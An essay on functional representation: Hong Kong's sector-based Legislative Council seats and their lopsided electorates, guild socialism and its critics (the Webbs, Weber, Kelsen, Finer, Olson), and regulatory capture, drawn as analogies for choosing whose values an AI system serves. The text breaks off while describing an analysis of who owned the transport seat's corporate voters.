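# Functional Constituencies and Their Capture by Narrow Interests

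## What functional representation is and why it bears on whose values an AI serves

Functional representation gives people a political voice through their occupation, profession or economic sector instead of through where they live. Hong Kong, which held its first elections of this kind in 1985, is the best-known current example. At the 2021 election for its lawmaking body, the Legislative Council, 114 financial firms were entitled to elect one legislator and 85,117 people in education, most of them teachers, were entitled to elect another, according to the Electoral Affairs Commission's *Breakdown of No. of Electors*. Each legislator had one vote in the same chamber, so a firm on the finance register counted for about as much as 747 people on the education register. The gap had narrowed only a little by 2025, when the two electorates were 112 and 74,987, according to the Commission's *Breakdown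 of Electors in the Final Register of Functional Constituencies*.

Finance and Education are functional constituencies, in which the voters of one sector or profession elect the members. In 2021 there were 28 of them, and they elected 30 of the Council's 90 members, three from Labour and one from each of the others. In a geographical constituency, the usual arrangement elsewhere, all registered voters living in an area elect the members. The financial firms are corporate voters, meaning that each holds the vote in its own name and appoints a person to cast it.

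Ireland adopted a different form of functional representation in the 1937 constitution that created its present Senate. Politicians, mainly members of parliament and local councillors, elect 43 of the 60 senators from five vocational panels, which are lists of candidates each tied to a field of work or service. Registered organisations called nominating bodies can propose candidates.

A corporatist chamber is a national assembly, often only advisory, based on corporatism, the doctrine of organising politics through officially recognised bodies of employers, workers and professions. Portugal under the dictator António de Oliveira Salazar had one, the Corporative Chamber, which advised the national assembly until the revolution of 1974.

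The guild socialists, a left-wing British movement of the 1910s and 1920s, supported functional representation. They wanted workers to run their own industries, with a separate representative body for each social function.

### Whose values an AI system serves

Each of these schemes had to define a public by something other than residence. AI developers now face a similar task. A company that builds a chatbot has to decide how the chatbot will behave on matters where people disagree, such as which requests it should refuse. One common method is to show people pairs of answers and train the system towards the kind they prefer. Another is to write a list of principles and train the system to follow them. Both methods use only some people's judgement.

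The people whose values a system is meant to serve in a given decision can be called its value public. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that developers have mostly recruited their human judges on crowd-work platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues would instead start from everyone the system will affect. If that is too many people to ask, developers could draw a representative sample, or the people affected could elect delegates.

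*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) contains the usual objection to aligning AI with "humanity", which is that values shared by everybody, such as justice or welfare, are too abstract to guide a system in a particular case. Leaving the matter to moral experts is also difficult, because reasonable people disagree about values and no expert can prove to the rest that one set of rules is correct. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) call this a justificatory gap, which supporters of a democratic approach hope to fill by giving a say to the people affected. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this is enough by itself and lean towards a mixture of expert judgement and public input.

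*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models stakeholders as voters, possible outputs as candidates, and the AI system as the rule that turns ballots into a result. This is a simplification, since AI systems have no campaigns or seats. But a rule about who may vote works in much the same way in both settings, so AI designers can learn from old electoral registers.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful future AI system should do what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and understood themselves better, so far as their wishes would then agree. The people whose wishes the system idealises in this way are called the extrapolation base. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online explanation of the proposal, defends a base of everyone now alive, on the ground that this is the simplest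 line people could agree on. Yet it also contains a safeguard that would give a smaller group a veto because of what its members put in. The idealised wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, would get a yes-or-no vote on the result.

### Why anyone would let stake decide

A person's stake in a decision is what they stand to gain or lose by it. The idea that people with more at stake should have more say is old and hard to dismiss. Philosophers call its basic form the all-affected principle, under which a person should have a vote on every decision that affects them and on no others.

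In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey make the fullest case for going further and weighting the votes. They argue that power in any decision should be proportional to individual stakes. They define stakes as effects on a person's interests, broadly conceived, so money at risk or strong feeling is not enough on its own. Their principle determines both who belongs to the public (anyone with a positive stake) and how much power each member gets, two questions that democratic theory usually treats separately. It implies equal votes when stakes are roughly equal, as they plausibly are in a national election.

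Suppose three people must choose between options x and y. Two of them would gain 1 unit each from x, and the third would lose 5. Under simple majority rule, x wins by two votes to one. If each vote is weighted by how much the voter stands to gain or lose, y wins by 5 to 2. In general, person i's vote on x against y has the weight |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|, where Iᵢ(x) measures how i's interests fare under x, and f is a concave function, which makes a gain count for more when it goes to someone badly off. If everybody votes according to their interests, x beats y exactly when the sum of f(Iᵢ(x)) over all voters is greater than the sum of f(Iᵢ(y)). The weighted vote therefore cannot produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A ballot is still necessary because an outsider may know how much a person has at stake without knowing which option that person favors.

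Fixed seats for sectors are at best a crude version of the principle, because the weights have to be worked out afresh for each pair of options. A bank has a great deal at stake in a banking bill and very little in a bill about school textbooks, but a legislator for finance casts a vote of the same weight on both.

Hong Kong's seats also rested on a different argument, that the represented sectors were useful and the colony needed their support. The Hong Kong Government's *The Further Development of Representative Government in Hong Kong* (1984), the policy paper that proposed the seats, praised the "specialist knowledge and valuable expertise" that such members had brought to the Council. The White Paper that followed referred to economic and professional sectors "essential to future confidence and prosperity". Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject expertise as a ground for extra votes. They argue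 that experts may persuade others in debate, but that knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests.

The appeal to confidence is harder to dismiss, and a similar argument applies to AI. In a comment on the Arbital page, one reader objects that equal weight for everyone is an odd choice if the aim is to have people cooperate over AI instead of fighting over it. Nearly every researcher, investor and regulator would lose influence they already have, and so a reason to cooperate. "Stake" can therefore refer to what a decision may do to a person or, more loosely, to what that person could do to the project. A tenant whose block faces demolition has a large stake in the first sense and usually none in the second. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's case supports only the first kind of stake.

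Even in that sense, measuring stake is contentious. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that it depends on a theory of justice, so whoever does the measuring must already have a view of what people are owed. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, think Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting votes is open to serious objections and defend another. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) gives the example of a for-profit prison owner, who may have a large stake in a technology, and concludes that designers should not be required to heed people whose interest is purely financial. Stake alone therefore does not establish a claim to be heard, and someone must also judge whether the interest is legitimate.

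### The four choices behind any stake-based public

Anyone who defines a public by people's stakes has to decide which groups to recognise, who belongs to each, how much weight each gets and how their votes combine.

The choice of which groups get seats determines much of who is represented before anyone votes. Hong Kong's 2021 list has separate seats for tourism and catering but none for homemakers or retired people. An AI developer who consults "clinicians, patients and insurers" about a medical system makes a similar choice and leaves out family carers.

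Changing who counts as a member can completely change a constituency, even if its name stays the same. The voters for catering are companies and associations. If they were cooks and waiters instead, they would probably have elected a different legislator. The choice of who counts as a member is also the one most open to membership gaming, which means creating, splitting, relabelling or recruiting members to gain votes or the right to nominate. Where companies vote, a person who controls several of them may control several votes.

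The 1984 paper proposed that the number of representatives should vary with each constituency's "size and significance". Unlike size, which officials can count, significance is a matter of opinion. The 2021 rules gave one seat to every constituency except labour.

Functional representation combines votes twice, first within each group to choose its member and then among the members. The first step can involve very few ballots. In Hong Kong's Finance constituency, the 2021 winner received 51 votes to 17, according to the Electoral Affairs Commission's *Results of Election*. The rule for combining votes can matter as much as the voters do. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options, and three respectable counting methods produce three different winners from the same ballots.

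Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the problem for AI designers slightly differently, into standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what they are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Standing covers groups and membership, and aggregation covers weight and combination. Measurement was a smaller problem for the old chambers, which counted ballots. Baum's main point is that designers cannot leave any of these decisions to the process itself, because the process does not exist until somebody has made them. Similarly, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

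Each choice has several defensible answers, and Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, observes that a designer could pick one for an indefensible reason, such as expecting it to deliver the result the designer wants. Baum also describes a tactic similar to membership gaming. If AI systems ever counted as members of the public, someone could multiply the voters by copying software. The records from Hong Kong, Ireland and Portugal, like the newer consultations on AI, are best assessed choice by choice, because a scheme can get one choice right and another wrong.

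### Telling capture from representation

Capture is a narrow group's lasting control of a body meant to serve a wider group. A legislator for finance who speaks up for banks has not been captured, because the seat exists to represent that industry. Hong Kong's Chief Secretary, the head of its civil service, gave a fair standard in a 1985 speech introducing the first functional elections. Members should be competent to represent their own constituencies, but with the ultimate purpose of "serving the interests of the community as a whole".

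Research on government regulators offers a stricter test for capture. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a book review in The New Rambler, describes the definition used by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. They consider regulation captured when the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns it from the public interest towards the industry's own. The reviewer rightly calls this definition exceptionally demanding, since it isn't enough to show that firms got what they wanted.

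The test has four parts when applied to a chamber. First, the pattern must last, since one lost vote proves little. Second, outcomes must depart from some independent measure of what the wider public wants or needs. Hong Kong's geographical members provide a rough measure for the years before 2021, when new rules introduced vetting for every candidate. Third, the group's own actions must have caused those outcomes. Fourth, the group must have had control, such as enough votes to block a bill, and not just influence that others could overrule.

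Capture can also happen within a sector. A few large firms may control a seat meant to represent the whole sector, including small businesses, at the sector's expense. Signs of this would be a handful of owners behind many of the registered votes, seats that go uncontested year after year, and membership rules that change to suit the sitting member. Signs of legitimate representation include open argument for a declared interest, elections that the incumbent can lose, and members who accept defeat or sometimes vote against their sector when the general interest is plain.

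Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars keep treating the plausibility of capture as proof of it. Their example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that set up a federal railway regulator, because the regulator could be made useful to the railways. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the regulator was captured, but it shows only that one interested man predicted it would be. Similarly, a lopsided register shows an opportunity for capture but doesn't prove that capture happened.

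An article on ProMarket lists three ways special interests sway regulators: spending money, controlling information and getting biased experts chosen. In functional chambers, a group may also be able to add friendly voters to a small electoral roll, which leaves it with less need of the other three.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical writing on functional representation shows what its supporters expected and which conditions they thought necessary, but not whether those conditions ever held. Voter registers are good evidence of which groups were represented, who belonged to them and how much weight each had. Comparing registers from different years may also reveal manipulation, though a new voter with a suspicious name could still be legitimate. Registers do not cover conduct in office, but election results show whether seats were contested, and legislators' recorded votes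 show which side members took, though seldom why.

Case histories such as Ireland's can trace the same rules over decades and reveal slow changes that a single election would hide, but they are hard to compare because countries differ in many ways at once. In court cases, opposing lawyers test the arguments for and against unequal votes. The rulings settle only whether an arrangement was lawful, and a court may uphold a rule that its own judges think unwise. Attempts to consult people with a stake in AI show how designers are making the four choices now. Most are too recent to show whether anyone has gained lasting control, so the useful evidence is in the design, namely who drew up the list of groups and who could change it.

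## Theories of representation by occupation, from guild socialism to its critics

Guild socialism began as an argument about work and grew into a general theory of representation. In 1906 the architect A. J. Penty proposed reviving something like the medieval guilds, in which craftsmen governed their own trades. Over the next few years, socialists around the London weekly *The New Age* turned this into a plan for national guilds that would grow out of the trade unions and run whole modern industries. The National Guilds League followed in 1915. Cole explained its aim in an encyclopaedia article, *Guild Socialism* (1922), as self-government in industry by everyone the industry needed, including managers and technicians.

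G. D. H. Cole, a young Oxford academic, was the leading theorist of guild socialism. He thought the argument for giving miners control of mining also implied that Parliament rested on a mistake.

### Why nobody can represent a whole person

In *Social Theory*, Cole (1920) argues that "No man can represent another man", because each person has a will of their own and one will cannot stand in for many. In his view, a representative can stand only for a purpose that a number of people share. The treasurer of a chess club, for example, represents only the small part of themselves that members have put into the club. Cole adds that representation gets worse as the purpose gets vaguer.

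Cole thought representation was at its worst in Parliament, where voters choose a member to deal with whatever turns up, although different problems call for different kinds of people. He did not blame the members, who had an impossible job, but he thought the job's vagueness left them open to corrupt influence, especially from the rich. He proposed a separate elected body for each social function.

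He also argued, more simply, that people care about different things and are good at different things, so a sensible voter would want one person to speak for them on schools and another on railways. A voter who has to pick one person for everything has good reason to pick somebody colourless who will do no great harm.

Under Cole's scheme each person would have many votes, one for every function they were interested in. Votes on any one question would still be equal, and abler people would get their way by persuading others. Critics objected that nobody would bother to vote a dozen times. Cole answered that people who weren't interested could stay at home. He thought a large, keen electorate was best, but preferred a small, keen one to a large one voting in ignorance on a vague issue.

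Cole's most practical claim was that a trade union can supervise its representative between elections, while the voters of a parliamentary seat cannot, because they stop existing as a group once the polls close. Those voters can either tie their member down with instructions, which events soon overtake, or leave him free to do as he likes. A union goes on meeting, so its members can advise and criticise their representative throughout, and can recall him if he does the job badly. Cole admitted that some danger remained, because people who sit on a committee together become loyal to each other and protect a weak colleague on the ground that "we can't let down old Jones". He thought only an alert membership could keep this in check.

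Cole's argument about wills proves less than he wanted. Even if people can share only purposes, all citizens share the purpose of deciding how their other purposes should rank, for example how much money should go to schools and how much to railways. That question belongs to no single function, and a general election is a crude way of putting it to voters.

The word "interested" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a person has something to gain or lose, or merely that the person pays attention. A nurse on night shifts may never hear of a plan to cut the late buses, while a retired neighbour who never uses them goes to every meeting about transport. Cole uses the first meaning when he says that people should govern what concerns them, and the second when he lets the uninterested stay at home, so in his version a tiny turnout need not be a sign that anything has gone wrong. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's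 stakes include only what a person has to gain or lose.

### Guilds, consumers and communes

Cole set out the institutions in *Guild Socialism Restated*, also published in 1920. The workers in each industry would elect the bodies that governed its guild, from the workshop through local and regional levels to the national level. Consumers would have their own councils, some for household goods and others for shared services such as gas and water. Further councils would represent the people who used the schools and the health service.

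Consumers had equal standing with producers in this plan. Masquelier and Dawson explain in *Beyond capitalism and liberal democracy* that Cole saw the two as "practically the same people" in different formations. A miner digs coal but also buys bread, travels by train and heats a house. Cole therefore saw no real conflict of interest between producers as a whole and consumers as a whole, and expected them to settle most questions by talking. But a single group of producers, such as miners, can still gain from high prices for what it makes, since miners sell far more coal than they burn.

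Cole put communes above the guilds and councils, as joint bodies of their representatives at local, regional and national level. If the mining guild wanted to raise the price of coal to pay for safer pits and household consumers objected, the guild and the consumers' council would first negotiate as equals. If they could not agree, the commune would decide. It would also share out capital among the industries, rule on the limits of each body's powers, and control the courts, the police and the armed forces.

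Cole thought of the top body more as a court of appeal than a parliament, and called it a "democratic Supreme Court of Functional Equity". He would not give the State this role because it would often be a party to the dispute, and no association should judge its own case.

That is a good reason for keeping the State out, but it also counts against the commune. A court is supposed to consist of people with nothing to gain from the result. The miners would have representatives on the commune that fixed the price of coal, and so would the railway workers, whose trains burned it. The miners could not decide the price alone, but every member would come from some interested group. The commune's work was also very general, so a person the miners had chosen for knowing about mines would, after several rounds of indirect election, be voting on police and war. Cole condemned the ordinary member of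 Parliament for being in much the same position.

Cole insisted that his scheme differed from a common proposal of the time to replace the House of Lords with a chamber elected by occupations. In such a chamber, every member deals with every bill. In Cole's scheme, each body would handle its own business without interference, and only questions that affected several functions would go to a higher body. Hong Kong's Legislative Council, Ireland's Senate and Portugal's Corporative Chamber are all closer to the arrangement he rejected. Their records are therefore a poor test of his whole system, though they can test his belief that an organised occupation will watch its representative closely.

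Cole left the list of groups open. *Social Theory* names three generally essential forms of association, those of citizens in politics, of producers and of consumers, and treats churches separately. Which organisations qualified was a practical question that depended on time and place, and the guild socialists could not agree on the answer. S. G. Hobson, who had written the movement's first full programme, disputed Cole's account of consumers and the State in *National Guilds and the State* (Hobson, 1920). By 1922, Cole reported, most of the National Guilds League regarded the State as a tool of the capitalist class that workers would replace, while a minority thought it could survive as the political representative of the community. The movement had largely stopped trying to describe the future structure in detail.

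### The Webbs' two parliaments

The guild socialists' main opponents on the left were Sidney and Beatrice Webb of the Fabian Society, who wanted public ownership under expert administration. According to Wright's *Fabianism and Guild Socialism*, the Webbs believed that organised groups of workers would exploit each other and the consumer if they governed their own industries. They cited ancient castes and medieval guilds as evidence, and saw quarrels between unions over who should do which job as an early sign of the problem. They also argued that nobody should judge their own case, the principle Cole had used against the State.

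Cole trusted people more than the Webbs did. He thought consumers' councils existed to tell producers what people needed, whereas the Webbs thought consumers needed protection. As Wright says, the effect might be the same. The difference matters if negotiations fail, because an arrangement designed to pass on information may give consumers no power to refuse a price.

The Webbs also saw a merit in general elections that Cole missed. In their account of democracy, each person is a servant in the craft they know best and a master in the general affairs of the community, where they know no more than anyone else. An engineer, for example, serves the public at work and helps to govern it by voting. If engineers had the final say over engines, they would no longer be servants of the public in their own craft.

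By 1920 the Webbs had moved some way towards their critics. According to Wright, they said this was because workers had shown more public spirit, education had spread, and people had learned better ways of handing responsibility to organised groups. In *A Constitution for the Socialist Commonwealth of Great Britain* they proposed splitting Parliament into a Political Parliament for foreign relations, defence and justice, and a Social Parliament for the economy and the social services. Voters would elect both by place of residence.

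The Webbs thus accepted Cole's complaint that one assembly could not do everything, but rejected his separate electorates. A country can divide the subjects of government among several bodies without dividing the voters by occupation, as the Webbs proposed, but it still has to deal with overlaps between those subjects. For instance, the Social Parliament was to control taxation, so the two houses would have to agree on what the army could spend.

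Occupations would have a place in management and a right to be heard. Wright doubts this amounted to much. One arrangement the Webbs praised gave the head of the Swiss railway workers' union one of five seats on the railways' governing body. It is hard to see how this would give ordinary railway workers the personal development that the Webbs now said was the purpose of democracy.

### The building guilds

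The movement had one practical trial. Britain was short of houses after the First World War, and local councils were commissioning them with government support. Late in 1919 building workers around Manchester, encouraged by the local branch of the National Guilds League, set up a guild to bid for the work. Representatives from the management committees of the building unions governed it. According to Cole, about a hundred local committees formed over the following year, and by March 1921 work was under way on about 20 contracts.

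The guilds ran into trouble at once when officials asked them for a financial guarantee, as they would have asked any contractor. The guilds refused, saying they built at cost, and instead offered a "labour guarantee", a promise to supply all the workers and supervisors for the job. They could make this promise because the unions controlled most of the skilled labour. They also insisted on full pay through bad weather and sickness, in a trade where workers normally lost wages in wet weather. Private builders objected to this as favouritism. The guilds' rules banned any payout of profits to the workers.

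Cole wrote before the guilds collapsed. In 1921 the government cut back its housing programme and withdrew the terms on which the guilds depended. They had almost no capital and relied on bank credit to pay for work in progress, and by early 1923 their national organisation was bankrupt. That March, *Guild Socialism* (1923), a review in The Spectator of a book by the Harvard lecturer Niles Carpenter, dismissed guild ideas as "contradictory, unpractical and often absurd". Carpenter still thought democratic self-government in industry worth developing, perhaps with the help of the co-operative societies.

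The Webbs had long argued that workshops run by their own workers always fail because a manager cannot give orders all day to people who can dismiss him in the evening. Cole blamed the capitalist economy in which such workshops had to trade. The collapse of the building guilds fits Cole's explanation a little better, since the immediate causes were problems with credit and a change of government policy. But the guilds had also chosen not to build up capital, which left them dependent on their customers and their bank.

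The builders' guild tested workers' management but hardly tested functional representation. It did not negotiate with a consumers' council, and its customers were local councils that residents had elected in the ordinary way. It also did not last long enough to show whether the builders would turn selfish. Another critic, Ludwig von Mises, argued in *Socialism* that the guild socialists' route could easily end in syndicalism, with each industry controlled by its own workers for their own benefit. The guild's ban on sharing out profits was a safeguard against that, but the unions' hold on skilled labour was the kind of power that Mises and the Webbs had in mind.

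### Weber, Kelsen and Finer

Critics outside Britain were mostly thinking of vocational parliaments, which Cole had tried to distinguish from his own proposal. The sociologist Max Weber attacked the idea in a 1917 essay on suffrage and democracy in Germany, and again the next year when writing about parliament. Prussia, the largest German state, still weighted votes by tax paid, and some opponents of equal suffrage were offering representation by occupation as a more "organic" alternative.

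Weber objected that a modern economy has no stable occupations to represent. Technology and business organisation keep changing what people do, and a job title is a poor guide to a person's economic position. A list of "manufacturers" might include both an independent owner and the salaried manager of a bank-controlled firm. If the law forced people into occupational bodies to vote, real power would stay with the cartels and associations behind them.

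He expected such a parliament to become a market in which economic interests traded favours and no one was responsible for policy as a whole. The important bargains would be made in private, among associations that the public could not supervise. Officials could play the groups off against each other, so the civil service would gain power, though supporters of vocational chambers often hoped to check the bureaucracy.

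The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen reached a similar conclusion in his 1920s essay on the nature and value of democracy. He argued that members of a trade agree, at best, on matters internal to the trade. Farmers also have views on marriage law and religion, and being farmers gives them no reason to agree on these. Moreover, trades keep subdividing, so a system that took common interest seriously would end up with hundreds or thousands of groups.

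Most political questions involve several groups at once. Kelsen argued that the vocational principle contains no way of settling disagreements between them, so either a parliament that everybody elects or an undemocratic authority must do it. Cole had the same difficulty with his commune, and tried to solve it with a council made up of the groups. Kelsen thought that would only move the conflict.

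He was also suspicious of the timing, because demands for vocational representation had grown louder among the middle classes just as workers' parties were nearing majorities under equal suffrage. If employers and workers each received half the seats, the larger side could never outvote the smaller. This suggests looking at who proposes a functional chamber and what they expect to lose without one. It does not show that the idea is wrong, and guild socialists had the opposite motive.

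In 1923 the political scientist Herman Finer published a study of the Federal Economic Council, an advisory body that Germany had set up three years earlier. It had 326 seats, of which agriculture and industry received 68 each and consumers 30. Finer asked what could justify these numbers. Allocating seats by headcount would give control to large occupations, and allocating them by output would give control to rich ones. Any other measure of an occupation's importance is a political judgement that the groups themselves will bargain over. He thought such a body could give useful advice, but opposed giving it a share of the power to make law.

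Cole would presumably have replied to Finer that consumers and producers should each have half the power. This fixes the ratio between the two groups by decree but leaves the shares of the separate guilds unsettled.

### Olson on small groups

The critics of the 1920s assumed that organised interests would press their advantage. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson explained why some interests organise and others do not. People who would all gain from a joint effort may fail to cooperate, since each benefits whether or not they help. This problem is much worse in large groups.

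A subsidy of 70 million to an industry with 100 owners, paid for equally by 7 million people, gives each owner 700,000 and costs each member of the public 10. If a successful campaign for the subsidy costs 500,000, one owner could pay for all of it and still come out 200,000 ahead. If the owners split the bill, each pays 5,000, which is worthwhile as long as the payment raises the chance of success by more than about 0.7 of a percentage point (5,000 divided by 700,000).

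For a member of the public, giving 1 to the campaign against the subsidy makes sense only if it raises the chance of defeating the subsidy by more than 10 percentage points, which a gift of 1 will never do. The public loses exactly as much in total as the owners gain, but it is reasonable for each member to do nothing, and it may not even be worth their time to find out that the subsidy exists.

Owners also have the advantage of small numbers, since a group of a hundred can notice who has not paid. Olson argues that large groups usually organise only if they can force people to join or offer members something that outsiders do not get. A doctor who must belong to a professional association to practise will pay the subscription whatever the association does in politics, and the association can use the money to lobby. Such bodies are obvious candidates for seats in a functional chamber, although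 their political strength may owe little to their members' enthusiasm for their policies.

In an ordinary legislature the 100 owners have to win over members who answer to the 7 million, but a functional seat gives them a member of their own. Cole's consumers' councils were meant to balance this, though they also face Olson's problem. A miner has a strong reason to attend the meeting that sets the price of coal, while a household that would save 10 a year has little reason to go. Cole was willing to let the uninterested stay at home, which would leave the miners in control of the meeting.

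Olson's later book, *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), qualifies the pessimism. An organisation whose members earn 1 per cent of the national income bears only about 1 per cent of the damage it does to the economy. It can profit from a policy that brings its members 1 million even if the policy costs the country nearly 100 million. If its members earned a third of the national income, they would lose once the cost passed 3 million. Broad organisations therefore have a reason to avoid such policies, and a chamber of a few large federations should do less harm to the economy than one with many narrow seats.

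Olson's theory does not always predict behaviour correctly, since large groups do sometimes organise, and people vote and march for causes from which they gain nothing. It works best for questions of money on which few outsiders feel strongly, such as tariffs, licences and subsidies, and these are common in functional chambers.

### The later defence

Cole's ideas faded on the British left but did not quite disappear. IPPR's *Economic democracy and the Labour tradition*, by the historian Ben Jackson, describes how Labour thinkers after 1945 kept the guild socialists' belief in independent unions but wanted them to bargain with management rather than replace it. The Labour politician Anthony Crosland doubted that more than a small minority would want to take part in decisions, and saw nothing wrong with people preferring to spend their time gardening. From the left, younger radicals accused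 union leaders of being an elite who no longer spoke for their members. Anyone who wanted to revive Cole's ideas now had to answer both objections, as well as Olson's.

Masquelier and Dawson point out that the British political theorist Paul Hirst, in *Associative Democracy* (1994), returned to Cole's ideas of free association and functional representation, but criticised Cole's version of functional representation and gave less weight to the attack on capitalism. Hirst wanted voluntary associations to provide services such as schooling and health care with public money. Members who disliked how an association behaved could move to another and take their funding with them. The State would have the smaller task of setting standards and keeping the peace among associations.

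Leaving an association is a better safeguard than Cole's power of recall in one respect, because a single dissatisfied member can do it without first persuading the others. It does not protect outsiders, however, since a subsidy that pleases every member gives none of them a reason to leave.

The American scholars Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers responded to the charge of faction in the early 1990s. They accepted that organised groups often serve themselves at the public's expense, but denied that groups are a natural fact that governments must either tolerate or suppress. They argued that law and public policy already shape which groups exist and how they behave, for example through rules on union recognition. Governments could therefore use subsidies, taxes and legal powers to encourage associations that are broad, answer to their members and cooperate with other groups, and could help people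 with few resources to organise.

This is a serious reply to Olson, whose own point about broad organisations supports it, but it depends on who does the shaping. A government that is independent of the groups can reward the broad ones and cut off the narrow ones, while one that needs their votes will find it hard to rewrite the rules that keep them strong. Cohen and Rogers relied on ordinary elected legislatures to stay in charge, so their defence applies much better to associations that advise on policy or help carry it out than to associations that hold seats in the legislature.

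### Predictions the record can test

- Cole expected an organised occupation to watch its representative closely. Contested elections should then be common, and voters should sometimes throw out a sitting member.
- The Webbs expected producers to look after themselves at the consumer's expense. Evidence would include members voting against consumer protection or competition, and professions using their seats to keep newcomers out.
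- If Weber was right, official occupational categories will fit the real economy badly, and a few firms or associations will turn out to control votes that look independent on the register. The executive should gain power at the chamber's expense.
- Kelsen's argument implies that a vocational chamber will either have little power or depend on some outside authority to settle its disputes. He would also expect its strongest supporters to include people who fear losing under equal suffrage.
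- Finer's problem of numbers suggests that seats will follow political bargains, and that the shares will change slowly even when the economy changes fast.
- On Olson's theory, small electorates with a lot of money at stake will organise most easily, often agree on a single candidate and win benefits whose cost is spread thinly over everyone else. Broad constituencies should do this less.
- Cohen and Rogers would expect the rules to make a difference. Where membership is open and an independent government can revise the list of groups, narrow control should be weaker.

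## Hong Kong's voter registers: who could vote and how membership was gamed

### From appointed members to elected ones

Until 1985 the colonial government appointed every member of Hong Kong's Legislative Council, and it had long favoured people from business and the professions. Loh (2006) argues in the collection *Functional Constituencies* that the new functional constituency seats let members of the same elites continue to sit in the Council, now as elected members.

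In their Green Paper, reprinted in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Extract from 1984 Green Paper*, the officials who designed the seats openly proposed turning the "present informal system" of choosing members by sector into a formal one. Every field that then supplied appointed members would get representation, and others could join if they were large and important enough. The paper suggested that the Bar Association and the Law Society might jointly elect a lawyer, the main chambers of commerce might elect businessmen, and the unions might use the method by which they already chose members of the government's Labour Advisory Board. Officials first planned six functional members in 1985 and 12 by 1988, but the White Paper that followed brought all 12 forward to 1985 and divided them among nine constituencies.

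Past appointments therefore largely settled which groups got seats. Later additions came from bargaining, as Finer would have expected. According to Loh, the list of interests with seats after the 1997 handover was a compromise between Britain and China. Beijing wanted a counterweight to directly elected members, who might be hostile to it, and many business leaders feared that such members would raise taxes to pay for welfare.

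### How a sector's voters qualify

The current rules fill 26 pages of the Electoral Affairs Commission's *The Functional Constituencies and their Electors*. In some sectors, voters qualify through an official licence or professional register. Registered teachers, accountants and social workers can vote in their own sectors, and each licensed bank can vote through a person it appoints. It is impractical to become an accountant or open a bank just to gain a vote, so these registers are fairly hard to pad.

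In other functional constituencies, the voters are the members of a private association. The voters in Commercial (First) are companies with a vote at general meetings of the Hong Kong General Chamber of Commerce. Those in Commercial (Second) are members of the Chinese General Chamber of Commerce, and those in Commercial (Third) are members of an association of mainland Chinese enterprises. A chamber therefore adds a voter when it admits a company. Loh describes this as the government sub-contracting part of the electoral process to private bodies.

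Legislators list the remaining voters by name. The transport schedule has 228 entries, from the Airport Authority to the Happy Taxi Operator's Association. The Magicians' Association of Hong Kong can vote for the member who represents sport and culture. The Technology and Innovation constituency has 77 named bodies, including 16 state key laboratories. Five of these laboratories belong to the University of Hong Kong, and each can register as a separate voter.

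In the Labour constituency, any registered trade union can vote if all its voting members are employees. Registration is a weak safeguard because it takes only seven people to form a union.

The same occupation can produce very different electorates under these methods. In 1988 the social services register had 172 entries, drawn from the voting members of an umbrella body for charities. Individual social workers now vote for the equivalent seat, and 13,974 were registered in 2021, about 80 times the 1988 number.

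### What one vote weighed

The simplest measure of a vote's weight is the number of seats divided by the number of voters sharing them. By this measure, a finance vote in 2021 weighed 747 times as much as a teacher's. A technology vote weighed 1,166 times as much as a teacher's, because only 73 bodies were on the technology register. Labour had three seats for 697 unions, or one for every 232.

According to the Electoral Affairs Commission, 8,579 companies and associations elected 21 of the 30 functional constituency members in 2021, and 210,675 individuals elected the other nine. That is one seat for every 409 organisations, compared with one for every 23,408 individuals.

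Two of the nine seats elected by individuals had very few voters. The 161 leaders of the Heung Yee Kuk, a body for the villages of the New Territories, elected one, and 678 Hong Kong members of national Chinese bodies elected the other. The remaining seven individual seats had 209,836 voters in total. The other 23 seats, including those two, had 9,418 voters, nearly all of them companies or associations. Of the corporate voters, 443 had not appointed anyone to cast their vote.

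By 2025 the individual electorate had shrunk by 12 per cent, to 185,277, and the corporate one by 2 per cent, to 8,397. Education lost about 10,000 voters, but a finance vote still weighed 670 times as much as a teacher's. The general register of residents stood at 4,138,992 that year, according to *Final elector registers released* (2025), a government notice.

Michael DeGolyer, a political scientist who contributed to Loh's book, calculated that in 2004 the average functional vote weighed 16 times as much as a vote in a geographical constituency. The same calculation gives 32 times for 2025, because the geographical register had grown by about 900,000 while the functional one shrank slightly, and the number of geographical seats had fallen from 30 to 20.

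Small electorates also registered a larger share of their eligible voters. Based on figures in the Daily Information Bulletin (1989), a government news sheet, finance had registered an estimated 87 per cent of its eligible voters and labour 81 per cent, but accountancy only 42 per cent. Olson's theory predicts this, since a bank with one vote in 142 has much more reason to register than an accountant with one vote in 1,609.

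### One seat's voters and their owners

Several names on a voter register can have the same owner. In Webb-site's *Corporate Voting in HK Elections* (2005), David Webb, an investor who campaigned for better corporate governance, examined this problem for the transport seat. The law at the time listed 191 eligible bodies, and Webb checked them against company reports and his own database to find out who owned them.

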